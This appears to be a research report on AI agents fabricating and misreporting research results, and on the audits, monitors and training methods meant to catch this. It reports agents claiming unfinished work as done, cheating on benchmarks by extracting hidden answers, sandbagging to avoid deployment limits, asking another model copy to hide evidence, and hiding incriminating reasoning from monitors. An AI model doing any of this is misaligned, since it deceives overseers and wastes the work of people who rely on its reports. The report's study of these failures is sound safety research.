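*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, describes a much larger project. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories published studies on a shared server and criticised each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments used openly available language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could rerun them.

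The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. In audits, agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. A ledger like this should prevent a lot of misattribution, but it would not have exposed a script in one study that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

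In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. One correction, quoted in Times Higher Education, began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". The agents also came to give negative results as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An agent that gets credit for a failed experiment has less reason to disguise the failure. But the figure of 20 out of 62 is hard to judge without knowing how many agents had something to correct.

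### Reading the paper and running the code

In the project's final week, one laboratory set up the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

The referees who read only the text were little help in detecting flaws. They spotted the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were flawed, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was flawed from 50% to 52%.

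Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code for three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each, including the script that overwrote failures. Another agent saw the editor's warning, audited its own submission and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

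A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees often had the right suspicion but couldn't tell whether it was correct or how much it mattered. Similarly, in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' reviewers listed the most damaging objections among many trivial ones.

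These figures count criticisms rather than papers and cover only points that a referee had already questioned, so they are not error rates for all 936 studies.

The agents were also bad at interpreting correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none, which is close to the TabPFN agent's mistake. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Either mistake could lead a company to abandon a good idea, though neither is fabrication.

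### How large the gap in new ideas is

According to Times Higher Education, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier, who gives the human figure as 90%, says the comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones. It included 125 agent studies and 166 human papers. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies.

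The comparison is unfair to the agents because all the human papers had been accepted by major conferences, which select for novelty. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints from the same months, two AI judges rated the human work only 0.39 points out of 10 higher for novelty.

However, those judges may be unreliable. They read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging setups the project tested failed a basic check with scrambled text. The judges also rated the agents' papers about two points higher than human papers for matching claims to evidence, even though the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The true gap in novelty is probably between the two comparisons, but neither gives a good estimate of its size.

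### Why these projects look better than the audits

*Into the Unknown* reports that all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check. The same model ran both of the main projects that Kirgis and colleagues observed, so the use of a stronger model can't be why those projects look more honest.

Much of the contrast comes from different definitions of failure. Kirgis and colleagues looked only for deception, and the TabPFN paper might well have failed the stricter check in *Into the Unknown*. Nguyen noticed that the TabPFN paper's main text described one rule for setting off the alarm and its appendix described a completely different one. Unless the agent used both rules, one of those descriptions was wrong.

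Two papers are also too few to show that the safeguards worked. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, Opus 4.8 invented metrics or tables in 3 of 100 runs. At that rate, both papers would be free of invented results 94% of the time, even without a supervising agent.

The best evidence for double-checking is the five false results that the supervising agent removed. But telling an agent to check its own work is not enough, since self-checks often failed in *Into the Unknown*. It may matter that the supervising agent was checking somebody else's work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments that agents ran at an X-ray facility under human direction, and 59–68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant. That figure excludes errors that everyone missed.

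The double-checking in the NeurIPS projects also depended on an instruction, and the agents increasingly ignored instructions as the work went on. In six-day projects, they still checked their subagents well enough to catch five false results, but they might not keep doing so in a project that lasts a month.

Good records seem to help mainly by making checks quicker. The editor could find three mismatches in 15 minutes because the authors had supplied their code. According to Maier, the agents' overall lead over human preprints in the blind ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from the human ones. The ratings are not trustworthy enough to make this good evidence for building checks into the process.

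Stronger models may still account for some of the improvement over earlier projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to automate four research projects with Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that is now old. Three of the projects failed. In almost the opposite of what the agents in the NeurIPS projects did, these agents reported success even when the experiments had clearly gone wrong, and described meaningless outputs, such as an error of exactly zero, as "successful hypothesis validation".

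But the task can matter as much as the model. Sol reported a negative result on the TabPFN question but left its reruns out of its InnovationEval paper. The InnovationEval task was to find a method that improved a score, while the TabPFN task was to write a good paper, which could be about a negative result.

### When fabrication is not the main limit

The supervising agent had already removed the false results it found, so neither NeurIPS paper would have done better if the subagents had never fabricated anything. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the lack of original contributions. The continual-learning studies would not have contained more new ideas either if the agents had been perfectly honest. Where checking is built in, weak judgement and a lack of novelty may therefore limit AI research before fabrication does.

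An invented example shows when this holds. Suppose an agent reports 90% of its projects honestly, and 20% of those are worth building on. Then 18% of all its projects are useful. Eliminating misreporting would raise the useful share to 20%, while doubling the share worth building on would raise it to 36%. But if the agent reports only 30% of its projects honestly, 6% are useful, and eliminating misreporting would more than triple the useful share. So the same weakness in judgement can be the main problem in a company that checks its agents' work and a secondary one in a company that does not.

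The people running these projects also did some of the work. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the 35 laboratories reported their own level of human involvement and that nobody fully verified it. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) says people also had to go through the agents' publications to decide which results deserved attention. Even at half an hour each, going through 936 studies would take 468 hours.

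Better judgement might also make fabrication a bigger problem again. The agents in both projects mostly reported negative results or small variations on existing work, and there is less to gain from faking those. An agent that pursued more ambitious ideas would make more impressive claims, which it could get wrong or exaggerate. It might also stop throwing away good ideas after one small test, so a company could get both real discoveries and false ones.

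Open-ended questions like these may not be typical of the research that drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on such questions rather than on improving an agreed score. Agents need less judgement when the goal is a score, so fabrication and selective reporting could limit that work more than poor judgement does.

The 936-agent project is also weak evidence on how much damage a false result does once others rely on it. Maier reports that citation chains among the agents' studies were no longer than expected by chance. The agents rarely built long chains of work on one another's findings, so an undetected error had few opportunities to spread.

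## Evidence from AI companies and the people who use the agents

Inside AI companies, people build on what agents report, so a false result can do more damage there than in a research demonstration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence from inside companies is needed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on how much research their agents do, but these figures do not include a count of false reports. The fullest description of misreporting in everyday use comes from an outside researcher.

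### A heavy user's account

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). The agents often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

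Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script failed with error messages, but the agent said the task was done.

On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Agents that had to build a complete software exploit (an attack that uses a flaw in a program) sometimes simulated most of it and presented the result as a full success.

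Greenblatt also describes a false result that led to wasted work, an effect the controlled tests could not measure. Several agents had worked in parallel on ways to raise a score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches. One of the original agents had got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging agent knew this but didn't clearly flag it, so Greenblatt wasted time having it combine the approaches and tune the mixture.

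Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, used Claude to write a paper and found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he asked for a band showing the uncertainty in a result, it dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and then smoothed the curve. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

Some of these problems take only seconds to find. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. He also set up the software so that an agent could stop only after stating that it had gone through a checklist, but this worked less well because agents sometimes made the statement when it was false.

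This is mostly one person's experience, with models that are now several versions old. Greenblatt also gives agents harder and longer tasks than most people do, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. In April he thought there was about a 70% chance that these behaviours would greatly diminish within a year, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. GPT-6 Astra's results in *Into the Unknown* fit that prediction but don't settle it, because it is about tasks near the limit of what each new model can do, and those tasks get harder as models improve.

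### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Greenblatt had less success with reviewing agents than Kirgis and colleagues, whose supervising agent caught all five of the false results they found. His reviewers gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but they sometimes concluded from misleading write-ups that an agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Reviewers missed much more when he had not told them what to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews.

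A reviewer's rating could therefore be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. This is a particular problem for a company that runs several agents on the same task and keeps the result that looks best. Suppose each attempt has a one in five chance of cheating, a reviewer misses half of the cheats, and an undetected cheat always looks best. The chance of accepting a cheat is then 10% with one attempt and 41% with five independent attempts. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he used methods like this.

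Better prompts and extra reviews helped. Where the problems were worst, measures he tailored to them resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. But a person had to design those measures, and his overall setup slowed the work and made the output more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent so long going through it.

### Whether safety research suffers more

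Greenblatt argues that misreporting slows research on making AI safe more than research on making it capable. He starts with training, where developers reward answers that score well. On tasks that are hard to check, the grader can't reliably tell good work from work that only looks good, so models learn to make their work look good.

AI companies have a commercial reason to reduce fabrication where customers notice it or where it slows their own research. But they could do this in ways that hardly help safety research, such as collecting better training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to check, or concentrating on research that has a clear score. Some of the most important safety questions have no such score. For example, if an agent proposes a way to control an AI far more intelligent than people, experts may not be able to judge its arguments.

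Greenblatt thinks the difference is probably modest so far, but he expects it to grow as agents do more of the work. If companies found general training methods that made models try equally hard on every kind of task, those methods might solve most of the problem for safety research too.

He doesn't measure the gap, and the two kinds of research overlap. Some safety work can be scored, for example by how often a monitor catches an attack, while some capabilities work, such as choosing an architecture for a much larger model, takes judgement that is hard to test. But if he is right, fabrication would do little to slow takeoff, because capabilities would rise almost as fast as they would with honest agents, and safety research would fall behind.

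An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned, replied publicly to the post. He did not dispute Greenblatt's specific claims, but he thought the post gave too little weight to what models don't do. In his view, they do not scheme against their developers or take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, and they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes, and thought he probably mostly agreed about cover-ups, though he was less sure.

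The two therefore disagree much more about how alarming the behaviour is than about whether it happens. Later evidence weakens the employee's point about cover-ups, at least for one model. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

### How much agents help despite these problems

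In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), also from April, Greenblatt estimates that AI tools speed up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He means that engineers would be equally happy to keep their AI tools or to work 1.6 times as fast without them. Engineers might estimate that their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but that figure overstates the speed-up because they have shifted towards work that AI does well.

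He estimates that AI progress as a whole is only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is one part of the labour in AI research, and experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

The engineering speed-up of 1.6 already allows for code that is sloppier and less reliable than human engineers would write, so it should include losses from misreporting that people have noticed. Greenblatt doesn't estimate those losses separately. As a hypothetical example, if misreporting reduced engineers' output by a tenth, removing it would raise the engineering speed-up from 1.6 to about 1.8. If the overall speed-up rose in proportion, it would gain about five percentage points.

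These estimates are guesses, and Greenblatt mostly gives them without supporting arguments. Anthropic's assessment is broadly compatible with them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Staff surveys are a weak basis for anything more precise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The 9% in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration comes from a different survey of Anthropic's engineers, which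 may have some of the same weaknesses.

Unnoticed misreporting by agents can also bias these surveys upwards. Greenblatt often felt that he was making good progress with an agent and realized later that it had done much less than he thought.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on an experiment and then invents the result adds as much to it as one that does the experiment properly.

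OpenAI's success rates are more informative. An AI agent judged whether other agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and the rates include only tasks for which it could find the true outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

An intervention could mean that a researcher caught a false report, but it could equally mean that the agent was stuck, the instructions were vague, or the researcher had a better idea halfway through. OpenAI gives no breakdown by cause. It also does not say how long the interventions took, which matters because a one-minute correction that saves most of a day's work is hardly a sign of failure.

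Undetected misreporting can make the recorded intervention rate lower than it should be. Suppose agents appear to succeed at 100 tasks. People intervened in 50, and the agents did another 40 properly without help. In the last ten, the agents claimed to have finished work they had not done, and nobody noticed. The recorded intervention rate is 50%, but it would have been 60% if people had caught and corrected the ten false claims.

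OpenAI's figures also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This avoids guessing, but it probably excludes many of the hard-to-check tasks on which Greenblatt saw the most misreporting.

Anthropic measures how much of its research and development AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI at AL3 can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

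Anthropic derived the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. If agents oversell their work in those records, the index could be too high. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even so, one of the losses from unreliable agents is the work that companies withhold from them, and the rise to 26% is evidence about that loss. Anthropic probably wouldn't let Claude lead a quarter of this work if supervisors had to throw most of it away. But companies keep some decisions for people. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and people there still judge which results to pursue.

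The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Reviewers look for bugs and poor design as well as false claims, so honest agents would reduce the review work but not eliminate it.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, about 50 of which go to people.

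The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the blocking rate doesn't measure fabrication. A security monitor might not block an agent that writes a made-up but plausible number into a results table. But the transcripts are the kind of record an integrity check needs, and Mint's figures suggest that such a check would have to be almost entirely automatic.

### How cheating changed Sol's time horizon

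Misbehaviour can also distort the capability measurements that forecasters use. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it.

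METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If Sol's cheating on long tasks counts as success, its success rate hardly drops as the test's tasks get longer, so the estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the longest tasks.

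METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. All of them depend on how well METR detected the cheating. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

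The 11.3-hour estimate is probably the best of the three for estimating useful research output, since a company gains nothing from an answer that an agent copied from the test. But it may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

METR's cheating rate measures reward hacking, and Sol may have disclosed some of what it did. Sol did better than most agents on the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, perhaps because its instructions there explicitly called for honest reporting, while in METR's tests agents have to satisfy a program. METR says that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

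METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these problems, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

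### Company figures that could isolate fabrication

A company could measure misreporting directly by drawing a random sample of agents' reports and comparing each with the logs. If 5% of 400 reports contained a false main result, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Grading took 28 minutes per paper in *Into the Unknown*, and at that rate the audit would take about 190 hours, nearly all of it computer time. The company would have to publish separate rates for easy and hard tasks, since the overall rate could fall just because agents were doing more easy work.

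OpenAI could find out how many false reports get past reviewers by planting known ones among the real reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also sort its interventions by cause and record how long each one took. That would separate the time people spend correcting false claims from the time spent on unclear instructions or broken software.

A count of results that staff adopted and later had to abandon would help measure the damage from fabrication. The total matters as well as the rate, because if developers submit twice as many code changes and still have to undo 2% of them, the number of bad changes has doubled. The company would also need to record why each result failed, since an honest mistake can waste as much computing time as an invented result.

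None of these figures would show how much faster research would go with honest agents. To measure that, a company could randomly assign half of its agent projects to an integrity check and compare how long each half took to produce improvements that survived a retest. Outsiders may soon be able to ask for such a trial. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'.

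## Experiments on reducing fabrication

Developers have tried to reduce misreporting by changing agents' instructions, giving them better information, checking their work during a run and training them to be honest. Telling agents not to misreport has worked badly on its own, while checks and training have worked better. But most of these experiments count only the false reports that one detector catches, so an agent that learned to hide its false reports would also appear to improve.

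### Instructions and information

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes two attempts to stop a writing agent from inventing ablation studies that an automated reviewer had asked for. The developers first told it in capital letters not to invent data, but it still tended to do so. It invented less once they also gave it a structured summary of the experiments, detailing each setting and outcome. They report no numbers for either attempt.

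The reviewer's requests came after the experiments were over, so an agent with no suitable result could only leave the criticism unanswered or make up a result. A fuller summary gives the agent more real results to answer with. Letting it run the missing experiment would presumably work even better, but would take more computing time.

Even with both changes, some finished papers described side experiments that never took place. These tended to be in the ablation and analysis sections, where human reviewers are less likely to notice a problem than in the main results.

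The developers had more success when they took a task away from the agent. Software turned the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. This supports the advice of Alfaqeeh and colleagues to insert numbers directly from the result files. The agent also had to fetch new references from a database of papers. The developers closely examined three of the 18 papers, which they had picked for their quality. None of the three cited a work that didn't exist, although some citations were irrelevant. The other papers may have been worse.

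The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old. But newer agents also break written rules, as most did in *Into the Unknown*.

### Checks that block unsupported claims

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested software that refuses to report a task as complete without evidence. Chen gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another old model, eight tasks that took a few minutes each, such as training an image model on a sample of data. When the only safeguard was an instruction to criticize its own work, the model claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of them.

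EviBound adds two gates. Before a task runs, three agents review a contract that lists the files, measurements and run record that would prove success, and they reject it if it contains placeholders. After the task, a program looks up the run in MLflow, an experiment tracker, and checks that the run finished, the files exist and any required measurements are within the agreed range. With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed and the first gate stopped the other. Total runtime rose from 24 minutes to 26, or about 8%.

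These results exaggerate the effect on fabrication. Logging to MLflow was optional in the version without gates, so an agent could do a task properly and still count as having made a false claim. In the version with gates, a claim counts as true if it passes the second gate's check, which practically guarantees a false-claim rate of zero. That check would also accept an invented accuracy of 71%, as long as the agent logged it and it was in the permitted range.

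The evidence for the first gate is weak too. Chen reports a 25% false-claim rate with only the second gate, but that gate had blocked both of the claims counted in that rate. The first gate mainly saved time by stopping tasks that were bound to fail verification, but it also stopped a task that the one-gate version completed. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because evidence either exists or doesn't, but an agent might behave differently on a second run.

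Still, even this basic check would catch an agent reporting a run that never started, and it takes little time. Such checks are not yet standard. Of the nine closed-loop research systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### A monitor that corrects agents as they work

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that evaluates the content of the work as well as checking that it exists. The monitor looks for 14 kinds of violation, from citing nonexistent papers to changing an experiment after seeing the results. One agent reads the full record of a run in segments, notes the goals, limits and results, and proposes violations with the lines that support them. A second agent, using a different company's model, rejects weak proposals and searches for violations the first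 missed.

To test the monitor, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 runs that averaged about 800 steps. RIDAR found 83% of the violations they marked, and 87% of the violations it reported matched one of theirs. Its accuracy depends heavily on which model is the second agent. When Siow and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of violations RIDAR found fell to 54%.

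They then applied RIDAR to 300 runs by six combinations of model and agent software. It found violations in all but one run, with an average of 13 per run. More than half of the violations were misdescriptions of real work or exaggerated conclusions. One agent repeated its selection of image models on 40 random resamples of its data and reported that its three core models appeared in more than 90% of the resamples. Only one of them did, while the other two appeared in 25 and 22 of the 40. The final system also included a fourth model that the agent had never tested in this way.

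In the live version of RIDAR, one monitoring agent follows the run and sends corrections to the research agent. When the research agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the monitor has reviewed the remaining steps. The research agent then has a limited time to fix any problems the monitor found.

Siow and colleagues reran 20 tasks with three agent set-ups and compared each run with the original. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Of the 328 violations removed, 198 were citation faults or misdescriptions of real work.

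The number of violations rose in 8 of the 60 pairs, perhaps partly because agents behave differently from run to run. In those eight pairs, the live monitor missed 85% of the remaining violations. It found another 10% too late to tell the agent, and the agent failed to fully repair the other 5%. Agents therefore seem to fix most of the problems they are told about, and a better monitor could reduce violations further.

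The full version of RIDAR counted the violations. It uses the same audit questions as the live monitor, and the same model reads the records, so both could miss the same violations. RIDAR's measured accuracy can be used to estimate roughly how much this affects the result. Suppose 87% of the violations it reports are real in both sets of runs, and it finds 83% of the real ones in the original set. Each original run then has about 15.6 real violations, including 2.6 that it misses. If the corrections fixed none of those 2.6, real violations fell by about 31% instead of 37%.

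The amount of research that a fall of this size would save depends on how harmful the violations are. If each had an independent 5% chance of spoiling a project's main result, the share of sound projects would rise from 47% to 62%. The actual benefit could be smaller, because many of the corrected violations were in citations and would rarely spoil a result.

### Removing the opportunity to cheat

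In the RIDAR tests based on machine-learning competitions, the answers to the held-out test were in a folder that the agents could open but were told not to use. In 88% of these runs, an agent let test data shape its method or exploited the scoring program. This figure includes milder faults, such as repeatedly adjusting a method to its test scores, so the share of runs in which an agent opened the answers may be lower.

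In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made cheating harder instead of just forbidding it. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to make small language models safer. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change later. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

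A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents also resubmitted unchanged methods in InnovationEval.

The 2.4% and 88% figures come from different agents, tasks and definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions. The search may also have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluations or select its best runs. But blocking access to the answers prevents one kind of cheating without anyone having to detect it.

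### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train honesty directly. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a second report that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the original answer.

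*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why this could work even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a real attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while cheating passes 50% of the time, so training favours cheating. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader 50% of the time, but a model that cheated can easily prove it by pointing to the relevant code. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, training favours honesty in the confession.

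OpenAI tested this with a writing task that required sentences of set lengths and a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader became worse at spotting wrong answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In tests that tried to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those, but if it misbehaved in 60%, the failure rate was 7%.

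Confessions could prevent much of the damage from fabrication, though not fabrication itself, because a team that learns of a false result straight away can avoid building on it. Agents often already know about the problem, and Greenblatt's agents typically admitted it when he asked. Asking for a confession with every report should take very little computing time compared with an experiment.

Confessions are less useful when an agent believes its own false report. In OpenAI's tests, most models that failed to confess were confused or had not realized they had made a mistake. The agent that reported "41/41" runs complete probably would not have confessed, because its own checklist was wrong. Lenient self-checks were so common in *Into the Unknown* that confessions could miss a large share of misreporting.

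Confessions can also leave out the motive. In one test, a model had a reason to answer badly because scoring above a limit would stop its deployment. After confession training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to problems people ask about but not to problems people haven't thought of.

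OpenAI calls this work a proof of concept. The method doesn't need anyone to label which answers broke the rules, so a company could add it to ordinary training at a much larger scale.

### Whether agents could solve the problem themselves

If agents could find ways to make their successors honest, misreporting might disappear quickly. The study by Chen and colleagues is encouraging but indirect evidence, because none of its ten target failures is misreporting one's own work. The ten include deception, hallucination, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Hallucination here means making claims that a supplied document doesn't support, and deception means stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false.

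For all ten failures, the agents' leading methods did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours at about $4 per agent-hour, so running them cost at most about $960 per failure, excluding the chips used for training.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on a combined test of the ten failures after about 60 hours and only 2,400 examples. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

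Misreporting in long projects would be harder to reduce this way because it takes longer to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method with about 30 minutes of training, and they scored roughly 150 methods per failure. In *Into the Unknown*, agents took an average of 14.4 hours per paper. Scoring one training method on 15 such papers would take about 216 agent-hours, and scoring 150 methods would take about 32,000. The small models in the main study also probably couldn't do the research.

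Shorter tasks would be quicker to score, but an agent that is honest about a ten-minute job might not be honest about a six-day project. Chen and colleagues are similarly concerned that safety training could progress more slowly than capabilities, because capabilities are easier to measure. They did not test whether their gains survive extensive training on other tasks. An AI company would keep training its models to get high scores, which could bring back the habit of making poor work look good.

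### Telling a real fall from a hidden one

Penalizing false reports can teach an agent to make them harder to detect. Suppose an agent can't finish an experiment. An honest report of failure earns a reward of 0.2, an undetected false success earns 1, and a detected one earns nothing. If a detector catches 90% of invented numbers, inventing them earns 0.1 on average, less than the honest report. But if the agent can also forge the results file, and the detector catches only 30% of forgeries, forging it earns 0.7 on average. Training would then make forgery more common.

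The table shows how this could look like progress. Before training, 20 of every 100 reports contain an invented number. After training, the agent has either become more honest or switched entirely to forgery. The last row assumes that repeating the experiment always exposes a false result.

| Per 100 reports | Before training | After a real improvement | After learning to forge files |
|---|---|---|---|
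| False reports | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Caught by the detector | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Exposed by repeating the experiment | 20 | 7 | 20 |

The detector's count falls by two-thirds in both cases. A company that relied on the count would believe its agents had improved, trust them with more work, and waste more time on false results.

If the reward for honestly reporting a failure were above 0.7, agents would have no incentive to forge results, but they might give up on difficult experiments too easily. Rewarding confessions separately from the original answer avoids this trade-off, but only if the company never uses a confession to penalize that answer.

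In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the answers seemed to improve when a weak grader scored them, but a stronger grader's scores indicated that they were getting worse.

It is harder to know whether GPT-6 Astra's good results on the integrity check reflect a similar effect. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. The AI news publication Transformer reports that Astra can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information and is very aware of being tested. OpenAI monitors full records of Astra's work internally, including its reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. Both safeguards are less informative if the model can recognize a test and control what its monitors see.

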